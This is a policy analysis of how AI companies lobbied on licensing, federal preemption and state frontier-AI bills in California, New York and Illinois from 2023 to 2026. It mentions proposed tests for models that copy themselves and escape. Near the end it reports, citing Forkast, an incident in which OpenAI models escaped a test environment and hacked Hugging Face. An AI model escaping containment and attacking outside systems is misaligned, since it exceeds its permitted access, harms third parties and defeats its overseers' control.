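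Other health advocates disagreed. Michael Siegel, a public health professor, told the Senate in 2007 that supporters spoke of saving "countless" lives because the lives did not exist. PR Watch argues that Philip Morris wanted this split, citing a 1996 planning exercise in which the company concluded it should divide its critics.

The motives of the act's opponents are just as hard to infer. According to The Washington Times, R.J. Reynolds said that the FDA was already overburdened and that the government should do more to teach smokers how to reduce harm. Both arguments had merit, but Reynolds could have made them even if its only worry was losing market share to Marlboro.

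## What AI developers asked for in 2023 and 2024

Outsiders have to judge what AI developers want mainly from testimony, official filings and the companies' own proposals, whereas they can read thousands of Philip Morris's internal documents. Several leading developers told the US government in 2023 that it should regulate AI. They disagreed about which models the rules should cover, whether a company should need permission to release a model, and whether Congress should create a new agency.

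### OpenAI's licensing proposal

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee six months after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. When a senator asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

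Altman said the easiest trigger for regulation would be the amount of computing used to train a model, with a threshold that officials could move as training methods improved. He would have preferred a trigger based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, without slowing down start-ups, researchers or open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. But he did not exempt these groups from every rule, because a smaller model could still do great harm.

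Altman also said that the license was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI might therefore have been able to keep selling GPT-4, then its best model, without a license. In his written testimony, Altman made a weaker request, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", according to *AI labs' statements on governance*. Registration is weaker because a company only has to tell the government what it is doing, whereas an agency can refuse to grant a license.

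Unlike the reactor makers of the 1950s, Altman did not ask for protection from lawsuits in return. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested giving people harmed by AI a new federal right to sue, Altman replied that he thought people could already sue OpenAI and that clearer laws would be good.

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

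OpenAI's proposal covered superintelligence, which it described as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. The company considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other Internet technologies, and it opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models well below the proposed capability threshold. The plan could have restricted OpenAI severely one day, but it would have cost the company almost nothing in 2023. It could have come from a company worried about future AI or from one that mainly wanted to sell its current products freely.

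### Microsoft's plan

Microsoft, which backed OpenAI and ran its models, endorsed Altman's proposal the following week and added details. A new regulator would license the development and deployment of "highly capable" models. Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, have outside experts test each model before release, and monitor it afterward. At first, a compute threshold would determine which models were covered. Microsoft called this threshold imperfect and wanted to replace it soon with a test of capabilities.

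Microsoft also wanted the regulator to license the data centers where developers train and run these models. Operators would have to meet security standards and, for sensitive uses, check who their customers were, as banks do. These rules would bind Microsoft too, but smaller data center companies would probably find them harder to meet. Microsoft anticipated this objection and said developers would still have several suppliers to choose from and could build their own licensed centers.

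Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the call for licensing at a Senate hearing in September 2023. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* pointed out that licensing could shield established companies from competition, and that Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees specializing in the governance of new technologies. Such a staff is a fixed cost, and fixed costs burden small firms most.

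Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had just published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) noted that the framework included many of the company's principles. This was more specific than supporting regulation in general, but the framework was an outline, not a bill, so Microsoft had not yet committed to any legal text.

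### Anthropic, Google and IBM

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, emphasized testing more than licenses. In a June 2023 filing with the Commerce Department, Anthropic (2023) asked the government to make developers register large training runs before starting them. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* proposes keeping the registry confidential. Outsiders would have to red team each advanced model, or probe it for dangerous behavior, before its release. If a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

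Anthropic also asked regulators to explain how companies can cooperate on safety under antitrust law. Ford's John Bugas had raised the same issue for the carmakers in 1966, but he offered cooperation as an alternative to federal standards, while Anthropic asked for both.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further at a Senate hearing that July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. He wanted to require new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that "this may be a necessary outcome". This was riskier for a developer to say than a proposal about superintelligence, because the slowdown could have affected Anthropic's next few models.

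Amodei left open how powerful a model would have to be before the tests applied and how the tests would be enforced. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee them. But NIST lacks the authority to enforce rules, as the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out, so Congress would have had to give it new powers or find another enforcer.

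Google opposed creating a new agency. *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (Newsio, 2023) quotes a filing in which the company proposed that NIST advise the agencies that already regulate finance, health care and other industries. It reasoned that AI raises different problems in each industry and that the existing regulators understand them best. IBM similarly told the Senate in May that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In July both companies told the White House that they strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator", according to MeriTalk.

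| | Who would be bound | Trigger | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Senate testimony | Developers of the most powerful models | Capability, or compute as a simpler substitute | New federal agency |
| OpenAI's superintelligence proposal | Projects far beyond the models of 2023 | Capability or resources such as compute | International authority |
| Microsoft | Model developers and data center operators | Compute at first, capability later | New federal agency |
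| Anthropic | Developers of new, more powerful models | Large training runs for registration, and a risk threshold still to be set | Undecided, with NIST overseeing tests |
| Google | Mainly businesses that use AI in regulated industries | The use of the model | Existing agencies, with advice from NIST |

Google could afford a license at least as easily as OpenAI could. If licensing had been an obvious way to shut out competitors, Google should have wanted it too. Google may have expected a new agency to interfere with its many other products, or it may have thought an AI agency would work badly. In either case, a developer's size alone did not determine what it asked for.

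### Promises without a law

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's commitments included testing models before and after deployment, sharing safety information with governments and other companies, and developing ways to identify AI-generated content, according to Longterm Wiki. No agency was responsible for enforcing the companies' commitments, and those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already on the market.

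Companies sometimes make such promises to head off a law, as the carmakers tried to do in 1966 when they offered to police themselves. But four days after the announcement, Amodei told the Senate that a law could go further than the promises by making the tests mandatory and requiring models to pass them.

President Joe Biden made part of this compulsory in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. The order did not require licenses, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

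Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and agree on good practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum admits companies that build the most advanced models but has no legal power over them. It is more likely to have influence by writing standards that legislators later adopt, much as the US Climate Action Partnership's draft shaped the Waxman-Markey bill.

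In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits that each company would set for itself.

### How the companies described the problem

How witnesses describe a problem can affect which rules legislators will consider. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings that the Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. Leach found that industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must stay ahead so that the technology reflects American values. Senators often adopted these ideas.

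If legislators assume that AI development is inevitable, they may discuss how to manage it but not whether to slow it down. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman later told the senators that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of a fixed length. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause to happen.

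Other documents from 2023 contain the same ideas. In its superintelligence proposal, OpenAI estimated that stopping the technology would take something like a worldwide surveillance system. Amodei wrote that the United States would hand the technology's power to adversaries if it gave up AI.

But Leach makes the companies' requests sound milder than they were. The study quotes Altman's remark about protecting smaller companies and open-source models as an appeal to the American dream. It leaves out the next part of his answer, where he said the most powerful systems should "be licensed in a very intense way". When Amodei warned about adversaries, he likewise asked for tests that might slow Anthropic down.

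### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union had already drafted its AI Act when Altman testified in Washington. The draft placed the heaviest duties on systems it classed as "high risk". In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had tried to weaken the draft while publicly calling for stronger rules.

In 2022, OpenAI repeatedly argued that officials should not treat its general-purpose systems as high risk, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*. Time magazine obtained documents about this lobbying through freedom of information requests. The high-risk classification would have brought strict requirements, including transparency and traceability. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained some of the amendments OpenAI had proposed.

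OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for its views. It said that in September 2022 it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft AI Act "based on that experience", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. OpenAI added that the act had changed a great deal since then and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

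The timing of those comments is a partial defense of OpenAI. The company submitted them before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so they do not show it taking opposite positions in Washington and Brussels at the same time. They are also consistent with its public position in 2023 that existing models needed only light rules.

But Altman was still resisting the act in May 2023. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. So the company was proposing strict rules for future models while trying to loosen a law that could apply to the products it was already selling.

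The AI Act became law in 2024. The next year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### The first accusations of self-interest

Witnesses and senators raised the danger of regulatory capture at the first hearing. Gary Marcus, a scientist who had founded two AI companies, warned that rules could burden developers so much "that only the big players can do it". Hawley said he preferred lawsuits because agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch. Altman had just said that regulation should not impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

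Critics soon accused the developers of seeking regulation that would shield them from competition. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. He described the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source models.

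In October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models. He argued that talk of human extinction gave their lobbyists a reason to push for licensing rules that would crush those models.

The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, of attempting regulatory capture. He argued that if governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, a handful of companies would control a technology that everyone depended on. The charge fits Google poorly, because the company had opposed a licensing agency that summer.

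All three critics also had money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that might have needed licenses, and he sat on Meta's board. Ng ran a fund that creates AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July, so anyone could download and modify it. A license requirement might have ended such releases. Their arguments could still be right, as could Altman's.

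### Exemptions for small firms

OpenAI's main answer to critics was that its proposals largely exempted smaller developers. Such an exemption removes much of the gain from raising rivals' costs, but it can still protect the leaders from a growing start-up, which would need a license just as it began to catch up.

The price of a license might not deter such a company much. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told the Senate that training a leading model cost about $100 million. A license that cost $5 million would add 5 percent to that. A more serious obstacle would be an agency that took a year to decide, or that refused a license because the applicant had no record of running large models safely.

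The exemption also did little for Meta, a large company that gave away powerful models. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have copied it, so a rule that required either could in effect have banned open releases above the threshold. Altman's assurances to the open-source community covered only less capable models. The exemption therefore did less to address LeCun's objection than to address the complaint that licensing would crush every small firm.

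### Researchers who wanted the same rules

People with much less to gain asked for similar or stricter rules. At the July hearing, Bengio called for licenses, independent audits and limits on AI systems with unacceptable risks (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). He also suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to download, which would have restricted open-source AI more than anything Altman had requested.

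Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency. He wanted regulators to go beyond the White House commitments and recall systems that broke the rules. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger.

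None of these three stood to profit from a license in the way OpenAI might, although academics can have interests too, such as research funding and public attention, and Leach classes Bengio as partly from industry. Their support shows that someone could favor licensing without wanting to exclude competitors. It does not show OpenAI's motives, just as health groups' support for the 2009 tobacco law does not show the motives of the company that backed it.

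OpenAI's position had changed by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency. OpenAI had at least as many competitors by then, so a wish to keep them out does not easily explain the change. But Congress had become much less likely to pass strict rules, which is when Vormedal and Meckling would expect strategic support to fade.

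## What AI developers did about specific state bills

Congress enacted none of the licensing or testing rules that AI developers proposed in 2023, and state legislators began writing their own. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about several of these bills, and OpenAI also changed its position on whether states should regulate frontier models.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By that summer, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing a model and preventing it from causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have to be able to shut a model down and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

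The July version gave the state considerable power over these plans. A developer's tests would have to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance that developers would have to consider. California could sue for large penalties even if the model had harmed nobody.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the bill's next committee that it would support SB 1047 if legislators made all the changes it wanted, but might not if they made only some. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch, so it doubted that state officials could yet tell which precautions worked. It wanted California to require companies to publish their safety plans and be truthful about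 them, but let the companies decide what the plans contained. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Suppose a developer leaves out a test for biological weapons that all its competitors run. Under the July bill, the state could have sued right away. Under Anthropic's version, the state would have had to show that the developer had lied about its plan, not followed it, or was creating an imminent danger. But if a terrorist later used the model to make a weapon, and the missing test would have revealed the risk, the victims' lawyers could cite the gap in the developer's plan.

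In 2023, Amodei told the US Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. In 2024, Anthropic argued that the science was too young for fixed rules, although it was even less developed when Amodei testified. The company may have trusted NIST more than a new state agency to oversee tests.

In August, legislators accepted many of Anthropic's requests. They removed the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The largest penalties now applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill still required outside audits, and another state agency could set binding rules for the auditors.

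On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, but worried that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, and that the attorney general could ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. It had also asked for 15 days to report incidents, but the bill allowed only 72 hours. The letter did not endorse the bill, but Anthropic sent it when most of the industry wanted the bill to fail.

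OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill the same day. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also pointed out that the bill covered any company that did business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt a company.

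In its letter, OpenAI asked for federal regulation instead of SB 1047 and listed three bills in Congress that it supported. They would have given legal backing to a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing, and paid for AI education. None would have required a developer to test a model. The main federal rule binding frontier developers was President Biden's reporting order, which a later president could revoke. The likely result of defeating SB 1047 was therefore no law on frontier models.

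Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with objections. According to ThePrint, Meta said the bill threatened to make California an unfavorable place to develop and deploy AI. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, said the state should probably pass the bill. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were.

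### California's SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts how California should regulate AI. They favored requiring companies to disclose their practices over dictating those practices, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their advice.

SB 53 dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident and may not punish employees who warn officials of a danger.

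Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, regardless of the model's cost. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of the model, up to $10 million for a first violation involving a $100 million model.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said it preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington had agreed on one. The bill contained much of what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including control over the contents of the plan, penalties for lying about it and a 15-day deadline. It required little change from Anthropic, which had been publishing a safety policy since 2023, but it let the state enforce a policy that the company could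 previously have abandoned at any time.

In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to align California's rules with federal and international ones. Under his proposal, the state would treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed the EU code and had a testing agreement with the federal AI safety institute. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, objected that the proposal would replace California's rules with outside ones and take away the state's power to enforce its own.

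Lehane's request was partly for uniform rules and partly for lenient ones. The EU code is more detailed than SB 53, so a company that followed it would still face strict rules. An agreement with the federal agency, however, was voluntary, and breaking it carried no fine. The legislature adopted only a small part of the idea, by allowing companies to meet the duty to report incidents through equivalent federal rules.

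Investors also tried to stop state laws. AiNews reports that two executives at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state AI bills might violate the Constitution by restricting interstate commerce. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI changed its position and, according to Gizmodo, "ultimately endorsed" it, which makes OpenAI a consenter on the bill in Korpi's terms.

### New York's RAISE Act

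In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

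That month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had no official position but that the bill seemed too broad. He worried that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. The bill would have exempted companies that had spent less than $100 million on training, so this concern could apply only to companies that were small compared with OpenAI or Google.

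Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law does not ban releasing dangerous models. It applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept one stricter rule, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027.

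Industry lobbying also removed a requirement for independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Springfield Business Journal reports that New York still requires one audit when a company first becomes large enough, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the audit requirement did not survive in New York or California.

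These accounts blame the industry as a whole, so they do not show how hard any one frontier developer pushed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended law when Hochul signed it and called for a federal law. Their support is weak evidence of what either company would have accepted, because the provisions most likely to hurt them had already been removed.

### Illinois SB 3444

OpenAI next endorsed a bill that would have reduced its own liability. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) calls it "an initiative of OpenAI".

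The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms, which it defines almost as the original RAISE Act did. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human involvement and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on the model. It could redact parts of both documents. As in Lehane's proposal to California, a developer could also qualify through the EU's rules or an agreement with a federal agency.

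SB 3444 gave AI developers the most protection from liability for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer's staff carelessly misread a test result and release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. If the weapon killed 60 people and injured nobody else, the families could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary tort law. If it killed 160, the bill would block those suits, provided the developer had met its conditions.

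Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). In 2024, Anthropic had likewise wanted the threat of liability to make companies careful. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain injuries to children.

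Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for SB 3444. According to PPC Land (2026), Niedermeyer criticized inconsistent state rules that could create friction without improving safety much. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. In May, after a month of criticism, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had supported the bill because the bill helped to coordinate safety rules, and that it had said nothing about the safe harbor and had not meant to endorse it.

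That explanation does not fit the bill's text well. Under SB 3444, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol only if it wanted the shield, and a developer that did not publish one would have paid no fine. Without the shield, companies would have had almost no reason to do anything the bill described.

In partial defense of OpenAI, it may have wanted SB 3444 as a starting point for negotiation. In April, before disavowing the shield, it told Politico that it wanted Illinois to adopt penalties similar to those in California and New York. Legislators often change a bill before voting on it, and Cunningham had said that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The bill never got a committee vote, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

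### Illinois SB 315

In the same testimony, OpenAI endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had announced on May 13. Anthropic also supported it. The bill's thresholds and most of its duties follow California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it adds an annual audit.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor with experience of frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the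 developer has substantially complied with the law and describes any important failures. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The audit mostly checks whether a company does what it has promised. It doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a developer could in principle pass by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly. But an auditor could catch a company that published a strong framework and ignored it, which nobody could detect just by reading the company's website.

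SB 315 also requires developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access to the public. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, but it does not change people's existing rights to sue, which SB 3444 would have restricted.

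TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the audits, saying that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without any national standard. Representative Daniel Didech replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5. Amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit, partly to address concerns raised by Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the audits.

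The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and the Senate passed it almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI supported SB 315 as part of a new strategy that Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI wants a "critical mass" of states to pass matching laws, instead of relying on Congress to set a national standard. The industry's campaign for a federal law had stalled, and Politico describes the state campaign as a backup plan.

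Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says every state should copy three requirements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane wants states to omit most other requirements and leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Congress could later turn the common rules into a federal law.

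The three laws already match closely.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

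Matching state laws save a developer money for the same reason that a single emission standard helps a carmaker. A company that has written a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York, and if a fourth state copies the law, the extra cost is small. An unusual requirement costs more, because a developer cannot easily build one model for Illinois and another for everywhere else. In 1977 Congress let states copy California's emission rules only if they copied them exactly, and OpenAI is asking states to do something similar voluntarily.

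Because states act voluntarily, reverse federalism cannot cap what they require. Illinois added audits to a legislative model that had none, and a later state could add something that OpenAI dislikes. The strategy can also make rules stricter, because once Illinois requires a company to undergo an audit, a similar requirement elsewhere costs the company little more. According to Forkast (2026), on September 9, 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that were awaiting Newsom's decision. One would require independent risk assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. The other two concerned child safety and biological threats.

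Forkast attributes these endorsements partly to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident may have made OpenAI more worried about its models or about how legislators would respond. But OpenAI had already accepted mandatory audits in May.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has often criticized OpenAI, told Politico that the company's endorsement of the Illinois approach was a pleasant surprise. Stan (2026) is more skeptical in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointing out that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that wanted federal law to override state rules.

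### How consistent the objections were

The companies' main objections to these bills were that regulation should be federal, that states should not punish a company before any harm has occurred, and that strict rules would hold back innovation.

OpenAI relied most on the argument that states should not regulate frontier models, and later abandoned much of it. Its 2024 letter accepted that states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and biased hiring, but argued that weapons risks should be left to the federal government. In March 2025, when 741 AI bills were pending in the states, OpenAI complained to the Trump administration about "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025). Fourteen months later it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI can answer that SB 315 relies on private auditors and leaves most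 technical testing to others, but the bill also gives enforcement powers to the state's attorney general, which the 2024 letter had opposed in California.

OpenAI was more consistent in wanting uniform rules, warning about a patchwork of state laws in 2024 and again in 2026. This was an argument against state laws when Congress seemed likely to act, but it became an argument for matching state laws when Congress did not.

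Anthropic also preferred a federal law but did not oppose state laws for that reason. It told Newsom in 2024 that Congress probably would not act in time, and gave much the same reason for endorsing SB 53 a year later. It did make a narrow request that California leave military uses of AI to the federal government.

The objection to punishing companies before any harm occurs came mainly from Anthropic. OpenAI did not raise it in its letter on SB 1047, although the bill's enforcement powers were among its most disputed parts. Anthropic later supported SB 53 and SB 315, which both allow fines even when nobody has been hurt. In 2024 it had already accepted penalties for companies that failed to publish a plan, lied about it or did not carry it out. The violations punishable under the later laws are similar, so Anthropic's positions conflict less than they seem to.

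Anthropic gave way on two details. It had argued that a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract people dealing with an incident, and it had worried that audits could become a way to enforce vague standards. It then supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits and has the same 72-hour deadline. The audits are narrower than those in SB 1047, since they cover published commitments and specific duties instead of a general duty of care.

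SB 3444, by contrast, concerned whether a company should pay after a disaster. Anthropic's 2024 plan depended on liability after harm, so the company had good reason to oppose the bill's liability shield. OpenAI had not asked California for protection from lawsuits, and Altman had not asked the US Senate for it in 2023. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 therefore departed from its public record, even if the company did not want the shield itself.

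The concern about innovation is the hardest to check, because almost any rule could slow a company down. OpenAI said in a 2024 letter that SB 1047 would threaten California's growth, but did not identify which provisions would do so. It later supported SB 315, which is lighter in some ways because it has no shutdown requirement or general duty of care. OpenAI may have considered those two provisions too burdensome in 2024, but the letter does not confirm this. Anthropic had named the provisions it considered burdensome, so when legislators removed some of them, it could explain why its concerns about innovation were "greatly reduced".

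Companies also cited the burden on start-ups, although the bills mostly exempted start-ups and the direct costs fell mainly on the companies making the argument. Anthropic warned in July 2024 that the Frontier Model Division might harm start-ups, and in 2026 Lehane made a similar argument about a patchwork of laws. Small companies may still reasonably fear that a legislature will lower the thresholds later, or that a large developer will stop releasing models they depend on.

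| Bill and outcome | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then judged that benefits likely outweighed costs | Google and Meta objected; Musk favored it |
| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | Asked the state to accept federal or EU compliance; endorsed the law later | Endorsed before it was signed | Andreessen Horowitz questioned whether state AI laws were constitutional |
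| New York RAISE Act, signed in 2025 and then amended | Supported the amended version | Co-founder criticized the original; company supported the amended version | Lobbying helped to remove audits |
| Illinois SB 3444, stalled in 2026 | Testified in favor, then disavowed the liability shield | Opposed | TechNet warned against separate state laws |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in 2026 | Supported | Supported | TechNet objected to the audits |

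## AI developers and the fight over federal preemption

OpenAI began asking the federal government for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. It turned to the states in 2026 because Congress had not passed the national law OpenAI wanted. Anthropic opposed the first attempt to block state AI laws, but in 2026 it circulated a draft bill that would have overridden several of them.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has seldom overridden state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any one federal requirement, and when state laws have begun to conflict but are not yet well established. The first proposals on AI would have overridden state laws without a federal rule to replace them.

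### The 2025 moratorium

In March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting advice for a national AI plan. OpenAI proposed that developers who gave federal officials access to their models through a voluntary partnership should get relief from binding state rules on the security of frontier models.

Republicans in Congress went further in May, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without setting federal safety rules in their place. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

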